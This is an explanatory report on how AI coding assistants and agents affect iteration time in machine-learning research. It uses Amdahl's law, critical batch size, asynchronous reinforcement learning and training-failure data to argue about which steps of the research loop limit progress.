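# Serial bottlenecks in machine-learning research and how AI coding assistants change iteration time

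## The research loop and its serial steps

Research on frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time, is mostly trial and error. A researcher chooses an idea, writes code to test it, runs an experiment, analyses the result, decides what to do next and starts again. This cycle is the research loop. Many of its steps are serial, meaning that they cannot start until an earlier one has finished. For example, a researcher cannot run an experiment until the code is written, or learn from a job that is still waiting for a machine.

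AI tools now write much of the code in this loop. How much this speeds up model improvement depends on how long the other steps take, especially the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

Most of a finished model's abilities come from two kinds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A proposed improvement can target either kind of training.

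### From an idea to the main training run

In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a stricter filter on web pages would give a better pretraining dataset. Before anyone writes code, someone has to choose this idea over the others on the list, because staff time and experiment compute are limited. Experiment compute is the computing power that a laboratory spends on trial runs rather than on the final training run or serving users. The researcher then decides how strict to make the filter, what to compare it with, and how large a gain would justify adopting it.

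Next, the researcher needs evaluation code to test whether the filtered dataset improves the model. The code might measure how well the model predicts text it has not seen or how well it answers science questions, and if no suitable test exists, the researcher writes one. The experiment code includes the filter, the job that applies it to the data, and the settings for the training run, all of which need debugging. Evaluation code and experiment code don't depend on each other, so two people can write them at the same time.

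The researcher first trains two small models that differ only in the filter and compares them. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) consists of interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies, who described small trials as standard practice. In their account, the time spent writing code outweighs the other resources a small experiment needs, and researchers find most bugs at this stage, before committing to a large run. Reinforcement learning experiments tend to have more bugs than others.

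The researcher then interprets the results and checks whether the gap between the two models is larger than chance would produce between two identical runs. Sometimes the researcher realises that the question was misguided, which counts as a bug in the wider sense used in the Forethought interviews. More often, perhaps, the answer is partial. For example, the stricter filter might help on science but hurt on programming because it removes forum threads full of code. The researcher needs that result before designing a second version of the filter, with a looser rule for such pages, and going round the loop again.

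A version that works in small runs is then tested in larger ones, because results from small models don't always hold for big ones. One example in the Forethought interviews is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It may do nothing for GPT-1 or GPT-2, two small early OpenAI models, although it works on their much larger successors, GPT-3 and GPT-4. Larger runs take longer and use more machines, so researchers do fewer of them.

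Colleagues then check the code and the comparison, and whoever is responsible for the main training run decides whether the gain is worth the risk of combining the filter with every other pending change. The filter becomes part of the recipe for a model that the company will release only after that approval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes much the same process from inside a laboratory, where researchers design improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the successful ideas into a core training run. OpenAI adds that a failure at any point can constrain the entire loop.

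### Which phases wait for which

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a more systematic breakdown. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that describes about 1,000 American occupations and the tasks in each. O\*NET's entry for computer research scientists is too coarse to be of much use here (the first task listed is to analyse problems involving hardware and software), so Epoch AI drew up its own list of over sixty tasks in six phases. It decided against sorting the tasks by stage of model development, such as pretraining or later training, partly because a task like writing experiment code would then appear several times.

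A phase's inputs largely determine when it can start, as the last column of the table shows.

| Phase | Work in it | What it waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put people and compute | The analysis of earlier experiments |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | A decision to pursue the idea |
| Build | Code and datasets | A design firm enough to implement |
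| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Working code, data and free machines |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's research | Results from the run |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Something to report |

The order of the steps is less rigid than a table makes it look. Researchers can read other people's work without waiting for a run, and machine maintenance is continuous. Epoch AI lists monitoring under "Run", but monitoring also gives an early indication of the result, so a researcher can stop a run that is plainly failing and save the remaining hours. The strict part of the order is that one round must end before the next begins. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) also links the end of one round to the start of the next, describing analysis as a source of new ideas and experiments.

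Epoch AI also rated how far AI automates each task, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where the task runs end to end with little or no human involvement. At level 2, a person still drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective, but they help show how a bottleneck can form. If a level 4 task feeds directly into a level 1 task, finished work piles up waiting for the slower task.

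### Turnaround time and throughput

The speed of a research loop has two measures, and either can change without the other. Turnaround time is the elapsed time from deciding to test an idea to getting a result the team can act on. Throughput is the number of experiments a team finishes per week.

If an experiment takes ten days and a laboratory runs ten at once, it gets ten results in ten days, or seven a week. If the ten ideas are independent of one another, this is ten times faster than running them one at a time. But in a chain like that of the web filter, each result determines the next version, so five experiments take fifty days. Hiring more people and running a hundred unrelated experiments in the meantime does not shorten the chain, because the laboratory does not know what the fifth experiment will be until the fourth has finished.

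Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) use the term "serial experimentation" in *When AI Builds AI* for research in which researchers use the result of one trial to design the next. In many fields, even top experts have to work this way because they cannot solve a problem by reasoning alone. The report, which came out of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes this point mainly about fields outside AI, where a trial may involve physical equipment. The same reasoning applies to training runs, though the waits are shorter.

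A laboratory can save some time by preparing follow-ups to every plausible outcome in advance and running all the experiments at once. If each experiment in a chain of four takes ten days and has three plausible outcomes, this approach shortens the work from forty days to ten, but it requires 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments instead of 4, and so ten times the compute. It works only if researchers can list the outcomes beforehand, which they often cannot do.

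Published figures usually measure throughput, since experiments are easy to count. OpenAI's count of experiments per active experimenter, for example, reached a record in August 2026, while the company's compute was also growing. That count alone doesn't show whether researchers get an answer about any single idea sooner.

### Amdahl's law

The standard way to reason about speeding up one part of a process comes from computer hardware. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, argued against the enthusiasm of the time for machines with many processors. About 40 per cent of the instructions executed in production went on what he called data management housekeeping. That share had hardly changed in ten years, and the work seemed inherently sequential. A special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely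 to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the machine to five to seven times the sequential rate, however many processors it had. Amdahl concluded that effort on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by very nearly as much.

Amdahl's paper contains no formula. The usual modern statement of his law is:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being improved, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole becomes. If the original time is 1, the unchanged part still takes 1 − p, and the improved part takes p/s instead of p. Dividing the old total by the new one gives S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s). As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), an upper limit that depends only on how much of the original time was spent outside the improved part.

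A hypothetical research cycle takes 10 days: 4 for writing and debugging code, 4 for queueing and running experiments, 1 for analysis and 1 for review. If an AI tool speeds up only the writing and debugging, then p, the fraction of the cycle it speeds up, is 0.4.

| Coding speed | Days on code | Days on everything else | Whole cycle | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 4 | 6 | 10 days | 1 |
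| 2 times faster | 2 | 6 | 8 days | 1.25 |
| 5 times faster | 0.8 | 6 | 6.8 days | 1.47 |
| 10 times faster | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 days | 1.56 |
| Instant | 0 | 6 | 6 days | 1.67 |

Doubling coding speed saves two days per cycle, while going from five times faster to instant saves less than one. A researcher who works through a single chain without a break completes 36 full cycles in a year at the original pace, 53 with coding five times faster, and 60 with instant coding. Both are real gains, but far short of a fivefold increase.

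The result depends heavily on p, which differs between kinds of experiment. If coding takes 8 days of a 10-day cycle in the small trials described in the Forethought interviews (again an illustrative figure), coding five times faster cuts the cycle to 3.6 days, a speedup of 2.8. For a large run with 1 day of coding in 10, the same tool cuts the cycle to 9.2 days, a speedup of 1.09. Two researchers at the same company could therefore use the same tool equally well and report quite different benefits.

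For turnaround time, p in the formula is a share of clock time. It is easy to use the share of someone's working hours by mistake, and the two can be far apart. In the ten-day example, if one person does the coding, analysis and review, that person is busy for only 6 days, 4 of them spent on code, and can work on another idea while the job queues and runs. Making coding five times faster cuts the hands-on time per experiment from 6 days to 2.8, so the same person can handle 2.14 times as many experiments. Each experiment still takes 6.8 days from start to finish, so turnaround improves by a factor of only 1.47. Unless experiment compute also grows 2.14 times, the extra experiments lengthen the queue and part of the gain in turnaround is lost.

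### Two ways round the limit

One way around the limit is to speed up several steps at once. If coding is five times faster, analysis and review take half a day each, and better scheduling cuts queueing and running from 4 days to 3, the cycle takes 4.8 days. The speedup is then 2.08, more than instant coding alone could give.

Researchers can also change which steps the work needs. Instant coding cuts a chain of five ten-day experiments from 50 days to 30. Choosing experiments well enough to need only three saves the same amount of time without faster coding. The Forethought interviewees mentioned several such changes, including stopping experiments early, testing at smaller scale, and favouring improvements that need no large run, such as better software around an existing model. They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could help. One thought that good researchers already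 choose well and that noise in the data limits further improvement. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI might gain a lot by picking more of those.

Amdahl's law also assumes a fixed task, but people often change the task. A researcher who can get code with little effort may add three more comparisons to an experiment instead of finishing it early. The turnaround time then looks unchanged, though the result is more valuable.

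Experts disagree about whether Amdahl's law describes the future of AI research. Toner and colleagues found that the experts at their workshop often talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation in mind. In the Amdahl's law picture, AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but people still do others, such as devising whole new research programmes or operating data centres, and these limit the overall speedup. In what the report calls the productivity-multiplier picture, faster progress soon produces AI that can do the remaining activities as well, so the slow share keeps shrinking. In one variant of this picture, progress slows down anyway because the research yields too little to keep the improvement going. In the "expanding pie" picture, progress may be very rapid but keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution. The pictures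 differ on how 1 − p changes over time, which the formula doesn't specify.

Steve Newman, a co-author of that report, had earlier applied Amdahl's law to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, in his essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. After a long discussion with readers, he acknowledged in *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that he had misread parts of the scenario's model, especially what it meant by a superhuman AI researcher. He still found its very high speedup factors hard to accept, but allowed that his intuition might be wrong.

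### Assistants, agents and three views of the bottleneck

How many steps an AI tool can help with depends on the kind of tool. A coding assistant is any AI tool that writes, edits or explains code for a person. Early ones mostly completed short snippets as a programmer typed. A coding agent is a coding assistant that also runs commands, launches jobs and works for long stretches without a person typing. The 2026 essay *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* explains that a model by itself can answer a question or summarise a document, while an "agent harness" such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code breaks a large project into a series of tasks the model can handle.

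A tool that only completes code shortens only the 4 days at the start of the ten-day example. An agent can also shorten the days for queueing and running, even though the training itself goes no faster. If a job crashes at two in the morning, an agent that is monitoring it can read the error, fix the script and restart the run, whereas a person would not have found the failure until nine. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November 2026, estimated that agents succeeded unaided in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching them.

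Either kind of tool can make another step longer. Chan and colleagues note that automation could shift people's work towards checking that experiments were designed and run correctly. If coding goes five times faster but the reviewer needs 2 days instead of 1 to review code that nobody on the team wrote, the cycle takes 7.8 days and the speedup drops from 1.47 to 1.28.

Researchers disagree about which step is the bottleneck, and three views are common. The first is that experiments and compute set the pace. Most of the researchers in the Forethought interviews took this view, naming the run time of experiments as the main constraint in a world with abundant AI labour. The second is that code and infrastructure are the limit. This fits the finding of Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) that most participants expected AI that could solve the engineering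 tests of the time to accelerate research significantly. The third is that the scarce inputs are checking and research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and interpreting their results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this view with two cases in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to spend on a real research question, and experts who had studied the same question rejected the agents' papers.

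## Why training runs and experiments take as long as they do

In the hypothetical ten-day cycle, queueing and running took 4 days, which faster coding did not shorten. Better engineering can remove some of that time. The rest remains because a neural network learns by making small corrections one after another.

### A chain of updates

A neural network contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the computer takes a batch of text, uses the current weights to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word), and measures the error, called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which shows the direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and completes one update by moving every weight a small step that way. Each update starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so update 500 cannot start until update 499 has finished. Many chips can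 split the batch within an update, but they cannot work on two updates of the same run at once.

The minimum length of a run is the number of updates multiplied by the time per update. A run on 15 trillion tokens with 16 million tokens in each batch needs about 940,000 updates. At 4 seconds each, they take about 43 days. If a laboratory doubles both the batch size and the number of chips, each update still takes about 4 seconds and the run takes about 22 days, provided the model learns as much from half as many updates.

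The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its first model, Beam. Pretraining covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs. The first 3,547 updates used 178.53 billion tokens, or about 50 million each. If later updates were the same size, the whole run took about 473,000 updates. Reflection counts 77 per cent of the clock time as productive, which leaves about 3 seconds per update.

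### Critical batch size

Larger batches reduce the number of updates only up to a point. The gradient from one batch estimates the gradient over all the training data, and the estimate is noisy when the batch is small. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, so each update can safely take a larger step. Once the estimate is nearly exact, doubling the batch doubles the computation but barely improves the update.

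McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with an equation:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of updates a run needs to reach a given level of performance, and E is the amount of data it uses to get there. Smin is the fewest updates that could be enough, however large the batch. Emin is the least data that could be enough, which requires very small batches and many updates. The critical batch size, Bcrit, is Emin divided by Smin. Since E equals the batch size B times S, the equation gives S = Smin(1 + Bcrit/B) and E = Emin(1 + B/Bcrit).

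| Batch size | Updates needed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of critical | 5 × Smin | 1.25 × Emin |
| Critical | 2 × Smin | 2 × Emin |
| 4 times critical | 1.25 × Smin | 5 × Emin |
| 16 times critical | 1.06 × Smin | 17 × Emin |

If each chip handles a fixed amount of data per update, raising the batch size from a quarter of the critical size to the critical size takes four times as many chips. The run is then 2.5 times as fast but uses 60 per cent more computation. Quadrupling the batch size again makes the run only 1.6 times as fast and uses 2.5 times as much computation. Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory would still have to perform a minimum number of updates, Smin, one at a time.

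McCandlish and colleagues derived a way to predict the largest useful batch size from a measure of noise in the gradient. They acknowledged that the derivation rests on many unfounded assumptions, including a simpler update rule than most laboratories use. They tested it on eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, and its predictions were correct to within an order of magnitude. The largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples to millions.

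Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured this threshold differently in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They took saved copies of two open language models, OLMo 1B and OLMo 7B, from various points in training. From each copy they started several runs with different batch sizes, trained each for 2 billion tokens, and looked for the largest batch that did about as well as the smaller ones. This critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The older noise measure gave values several orders of magnitude too low.

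This result suggests using small batches early and larger ones later. When Merrill and colleagues trained a 1B model this way, doubling the batch size twice, it reached a slightly better loss than the original with 43 per cent fewer updates. Their threshold depends on how much extra loss counts as a difference, and they acknowledge choosing the tolerance of 0.01 arbitrarily.

The critical batch size seems to depend much more on the amount of training data than on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted in 2024, in which the critical batch is about 22.9 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the total number of training tokens. With ten times as much data, the batch can grow about threefold, so training still needs 3.4 times as many sequential updates, no matter how many chips a laboratory can buy. For Beam's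 23.8 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of 44 million tokens, close to the 50 million that Reflection used. This is a long extrapolation, since the experiments that relied on the formula used at most 152 billion tokens.

Some training set-ups tolerate larger batches than the formula implies. For a run on 10.4 billion tokens, the formula puts the threshold at about 1.2 million tokens per batch, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports that the loss in such a run changed by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens.

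The threshold also varies with the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into an update. *Muon* (2025) reports that the newer optimiser Muon needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than the widely used AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows with larger batches. However, each Muon update takes more computation. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports a typical overhead of 10 to 20 per cent when each chip has only a small share of the batch.

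These thresholds are less precise than they appear. Researchers often find them by looking for a bend in a plotted curve, but *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) points out that such a curve can have several bends or none that matters. The batch size that gives the best final model is a separate quantity. There is little research on it, which *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) attributes to the cost of the experiments.

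### The floor on time per update

A laboratory that has reached the critical batch size can still speed up training by dividing each batch among more chips, until communication between the chips becomes the main delay. Each update passes through the model's layers in order, then back through them in reverse to calculate the gradient. The chips then combine their results before the next update begins. Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but not the number of layers or the delay in sending a message. It also leaves the chips less arithmetic to do while data is in transit.

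Beam's published figures allow a rough estimate of how much longer a training update takes than its arithmetic alone would. Each GPU handled about 8,200 tokens per update, and the model uses 23.4 billion of its parameters on each token. At the chips' peak speed, the arithmetic for one update would take about half a second. In steady training the GPUs ran at 21 per cent of peak, so an update took about 2.4 seconds. Communication accounts for only part of the difference, because the speed of many operations also depends on how fast a chip can read its own memory.

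The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes two cases in which communication between GPUs slowed training. One small routine occupied so much of each GPU that it delayed messages between chips, and replacing it shortened every update by 10 per cent. Collecting statistics about the model's health caused a longer delay. Each statistic needed its own exchange among roughly 6,000 GPUs, and collecting them all took about 15 seconds, several times as long as the update itself. Reflection combined the exchanges and cut this to about 1 second. An AI tool could shorten the run itself by helping to improve low-level code of this kind.

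The floor will matter more for larger runs. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) models the combined effect of message delays, critical batch size and the number of layers. With chips such as Nvidia's H100 and the methods of 2024, efficiency falls in runs above 10^28 arithmetic operations, and runs above 10^31 become infeasible. Beam's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 operations by the usual estimate, about three million times fewer than the upper limit, and better hardware or methods could raise that limit.

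### Waits in reinforcement learning

Pretraining uses text that already exists, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own training data. It generates each answer one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. Adding chips allows more answers to be generated at once but does little to speed up a single long answer. At 50 tokens per second, for example, a 60,000-token answer takes 20 minutes.

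Tasks that involve tools take longer still. The model may run a command in a sandbox, an isolated computer set up for the task, and read the output before it continues. Grading adds another wait, which for code means running tests. For some Beam tasks, a second model also reviewed, and could reject, solutions that had passed the automatic checks.

In synchronous training, the simplest arrangement, the system waits for every answer in the batch before it updates the model. A few very long answers, called stragglers, therefore delay the update. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a source of substantial idle time. If most answers take 5 minutes and the slowest takes 20, many chips sit idle for 15 minutes. At one update every 20 minutes, a thousand updates take about two weeks.

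Asynchronous training removes this wait by generating answers and updating the model at the same time. Some chips generate answers continuously, while others update the model with whatever answers are ready and send out the new weights. Generation accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning for language models, according to *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026). To train Beam, Reflection accordingly assigned up to 8,576 GPUs to generation and 1,920 to updating the model. About 110,000 attempts were in progress at once, and new weights reached the generating chips in 12 seconds. The training produced over 100 million attempts in about four weeks.

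The drawback is that the training data is stale. The model has already changed by the time an answer reaches the training chips, so the update corrects the behaviour of an older version. A long Beam attempt could begin under one version of the weights and end under another. Training becomes harder and less efficient as the delay grows, according to *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026). A system can therefore produce more answers per hour but learn less from each.

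Whether a laboratory can reduce the delay depends on where it arises. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates that happen while the model is still writing an answer from those made while the finished answer waits to be used. Shortening the queue of finished answers reduces only the second kind. On six sets of mathematics problems, models learned better with the paper's method of controlling staleness than with unfiltered asynchronous training, and the method kept the time savings.

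In Beam's case, the largest source of staleness was the difference in how long attempts in the same group took. Many reinforcement learning methods score an answer by comparing it with other attempts at the same task, so a quick answer can't be scored until the slowest attempt in its group finishes. Starting more attempts did not always help. In a test before the main run, Reflection found that running more at once than the generating chips could handle added delay without increasing output.

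Asynchronous training mostly improves throughput within a run. A researcher who changes the grading rule still has to wait for the model to attempt tasks under the new rule, and then for enough updates to see an effect.

### Queues, start-up and failures

A training job also takes time to start up before its first update, and large jobs go through startup more than once. The most detailed public figures come from the Chinese company ByteDance, where *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 28,000 jobs recorded on one cluster over a week.

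| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Queueing for chips | About 100 seconds, occasionally several hours |
| Allocating machines | A few seconds |
| Loading the software image | 20 to 40 seconds |
| Installing packages and checking machines | 100 to 300 seconds |
| Starting the program and loading saved weights | 100 to 200 seconds |

Jobs on more than 100 GPUs usually took 6 or 7 minutes to start, and some took 15 or more, partly because every machine has to wait for the slowest. In a job on 11,520 GPUs, most machines installed their packages within 60 seconds, but fewer than 1 per cent took up to 92 seconds, and the others sat idle until those finished. Li and colleagues built a system, BootSeer, that halved start-up time, partly by saving the installed packages for the next start.

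Typical queue times may not be this short elsewhere. The figure covers one week on one cluster and leaves out experiments that researchers never submitted because their team had no spare compute.

Start-up also includes compilation, in which software translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. Reflection kept some of the compiled code on each machine's local disk so that a restarted job could reuse it.

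A few minutes of start-up time hardly matter in a run that lasts for weeks, unless the job keeps restarting. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, 10 of them for debugging. At 6 or 7 minutes each, the start-ups took nearly 3 hours in total.

Hardware failures cause many restarts in large runs. The chips have to exchange results at every update, so a single broken GPU or network link can stop the whole job, as *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) explains in its study of a 504-GPU cluster. The risk grows with the number of parts. If a network link lasts five years on average, a cluster with 100,000 links will have one fail about every 26 minutes. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate of less than half an hour to the first failure. It also describes partial failures, in which the network slows down but keeps running. Those caused by congestion last 72 minutes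 on average.

Pretraining for Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, ran for 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, with a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours. Recovering from a failure on that cluster could take tens of minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025).

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pretraining run that recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. After an interruption, the median time to the next update was 9.7 minutes, a little over half of it spent detecting the fault, shutting down and finding replacement machines. The job resumed from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Reflection saved a checkpoint every 250 updates, so a crash could destroy up to about 13 minutes of work.

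After a restart, the job also typically took 34 minutes to get back to 90 per cent of normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. Reflection estimated that a typical restart delayed training by roughly an hour.

About 5 of the 21.9 days were unproductive. Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days, and failures and recovery took up more than 3. Engineers restarted the job with several fixes before the last fifth of the run, and the productive share of the time rose from 73.2 to 92.3 per cent. Better software can therefore shorten a run, although the updates must still happen one after another.

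Beam's reinforcement learning was less fragile in one respect, because only about 16 per cent of failures were trainer failures, which force the whole job to restart. When a machine generating attempts failed, the system could replace it while training continued, although the interrupted attempts had to start over.

People also interrupt training jobs to change code or data. In *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months, and 17.3 per cent of the incidents were manual restarts for such changes. Some apparent machine failures were programming errors. In jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, engineers traced 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, to their colleagues' code.

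How long a failure lasts depends mainly on how hard it is to find. When a job crashes with a clear error message, ByteDance's engineers usually detect the problem in about a minute and locate it within 2 to 15 minutes. One job that froze without an error took more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and a GPU that was silently making arithmetic errors took more than 8 hours of testing to find. Wan and colleagues used automated detection and recovery to keep a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97 per cent of the time.

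Trained models then have to be evaluated. Measuring the loss on unseen text is quick because the text already exists. Testing a model as an agent takes longer because the model has to generate long answers and make tool calls, as in reinforcement learning. Researchers may also need to repeat runs to confirm small gains. Reflection compared training recipes by how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss, and found that differences below 5 per cent could come from chance alone.

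### Typical durations

Final training runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that, among the models trained with the most compute, run length has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.7 a year and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.4. For the wider group of notable models since 2010, run length grew by a factor of only 1.2 a year in Epoch AI's data.

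The trend toward longer frontier training runs probably can't continue for long. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a laboratory may do better to start later than to begin a very long run on today's equipment. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months and expects frontier runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop lengthening, laboratories would need more chips to keep compute growing at the same pace.

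*Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* tests Epoch AI's model against past training runs and finds their lengths consistent with all but the shortest of the model's proposed limits on run length. But the data doesn't support the model's assumption that developers choose a run length to get the most computation per dollar before a fixed deadline.

Experiments are much shorter than final runs, and developers publish less about them. The table combines published durations with estimates from Beam's figures.

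| Job | GPUs | Duration | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 8 | About 3 minutes | Inferred |
| Short feature tests at ByteDance | Not given | A few hours or less | Published |
| Calibrating a compressed version of Beam | 8 | About 6 hours | Published |
| 0.5 billion active parameters | 64 | About 18 hours | Inferred |
| Beam's first stage of training on longer texts | Not given | 69 hours | Published |
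| 6 billion active parameters | 1,024 | About a week | Inferred |
| Beam's pretraining | 6,144 | 21.9 days | Published |
| Beam's reinforcement learning | About 10,500 | About 4 weeks | Published |
| Llama 3's pretraining | 16,384 | 54 days | Published |
| ByteDance's long training job | 9,600 | 3 months | Published |

The 3-minute estimate assumes that the GPUs run at the same share of peak speed as in Beam's pretraining. The estimates for 0.5 and 6 billion parameters scale down Beam's productive pretraining time, assuming the same amount of text per parameter, which makes compute proportional to the square of model size. With a tenth as much text, the 18-hour experiment would take less than 2 hours. Reflection tested changes on models with about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, but the GPU counts in the inferred rows are illustrative.

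For the smallest experiments, training may take less time than starting the job. Halving start-up time would then shorten turnaround more than doubling the number of chips would.

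## The view that experiments and compute set the pace

In 2025, a participant in an online discussion about AI progress passed on a report from someone who wrote code about three times as fast with AI help and whose new bottleneck was waiting for experiments to run. The report is anonymous and second-hand, and another participant, who programmed most days, put their own gain at 1.5 to 2 times. But Amdahl's law predicts this shift in the bottleneck. In the ten-day example, coding three times faster shortens the cycle to 7.3 days, more than half of which is queueing and running.

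People who think experiments and compute set the pace expect faster coding mostly to get researchers into the queue for compute sooner. Suppose a team writes ten experiments a week and its share of the cluster can run twelve. With an assistant, the team writes fifteen, but the cluster still runs twelve. The backlog grows by three a week, and after eight weeks a new experiment waits two weeks for its turn. Coding is 50 per cent faster, but throughput has risen by only 20 per cent and turnaround is probably worse. A sensible team would drop its weakest ideas long before then, so much of the extra code would go unused.

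O'Shei (2026) likewise argues, in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, that teams that can now debug failures in hours instead of days still need cluster time, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model.

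### What researchers expect from almost unlimited labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked its five interviewees to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee of their company. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, giving the company 900 times as much research labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate, and the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

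The interviewees picked a past project that had lasted at least a month, estimated how long it would take in this scenario, and named what would stop it from going faster. They then did the same for the next 3, 10 and 30 years of AI progress. The most cautious expected 3 years of progress to take 2 years, and 30 years to take 10. The most optimistic expected 60 years of progress in 3 years. One said that laboratories already had a backlog of tasks waiting for compute, so extra labour would not bring enormous speedups. Another could list many places to look for improvements, from model architecture to data selection, but testing any of them would need compute.

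People who agree that compute is the main limit therefore still disagree widely about how tight that limit is. If the copies' thinking speed were the only change, then by Amdahl's law a threefold overall gain would mean that faster thinking could not shorten about 31 per cent of research time. For a twentyfold gain, that share would be less than 2 per cent.

Forethought found the five interviewees through its professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The interviews also predate today's coding agents, but that matters less because the interviewees considered a scenario with far more labour than any current tool provides.

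By contrast, the eight researchers Epoch AI interviewed, who worked in industry, nonprofit and academic laboratories, all described coding and debugging as time-consuming, while forming hypotheses seemed to take relatively little time. They all expected AI to speed up their research over the next five years mainly by automating engineering. One said that an AI able to carry out well-defined experiments, such as replacing one component of a model and measuring the effect, would automate work that takes up 60 per cent of their time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

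These answers are weaker evidence against the compute view than they first appear, because the interviewees were mostly describing their working hours, which leave out jobs that run overnight. Epoch AI also lists high compute requirements among the possible obstacles to automation, particularly for agents that run their own experiments.

### The ladder of experiment sizes

The case for compute rests partly on the fact that small models can't settle every research question. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, look good only at large scale. Epoch AI thinks small models would plausibly also have gained little from reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering.

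A laboratory that compares ideas in small runs can pick the wrong one. In a hypothetical case, idea A cuts the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.3 in runs of any size. Idea B saves nothing in a run of 10^19 arithmetic operations, but the factor by which it cuts compute is multiplied by 1.5 with every tenfold increase in run size. A laboratory that tests both at 10^19 operations keeps A and discards B, which would have cut compute by a factor of about 5 at 10^23.

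Gundlach and colleagues measured a real case of this kind in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trends to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

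Most of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer and the 2022 "Chinchilla" correction, which changed the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. The value of both changes grows with scale. The other innovations in the study added little. On this evidence, much of the apparent progress from new ideas could be the growing benefit of a few old ones as training runs get bigger, and faster coding would not produce that benefit without more compute.

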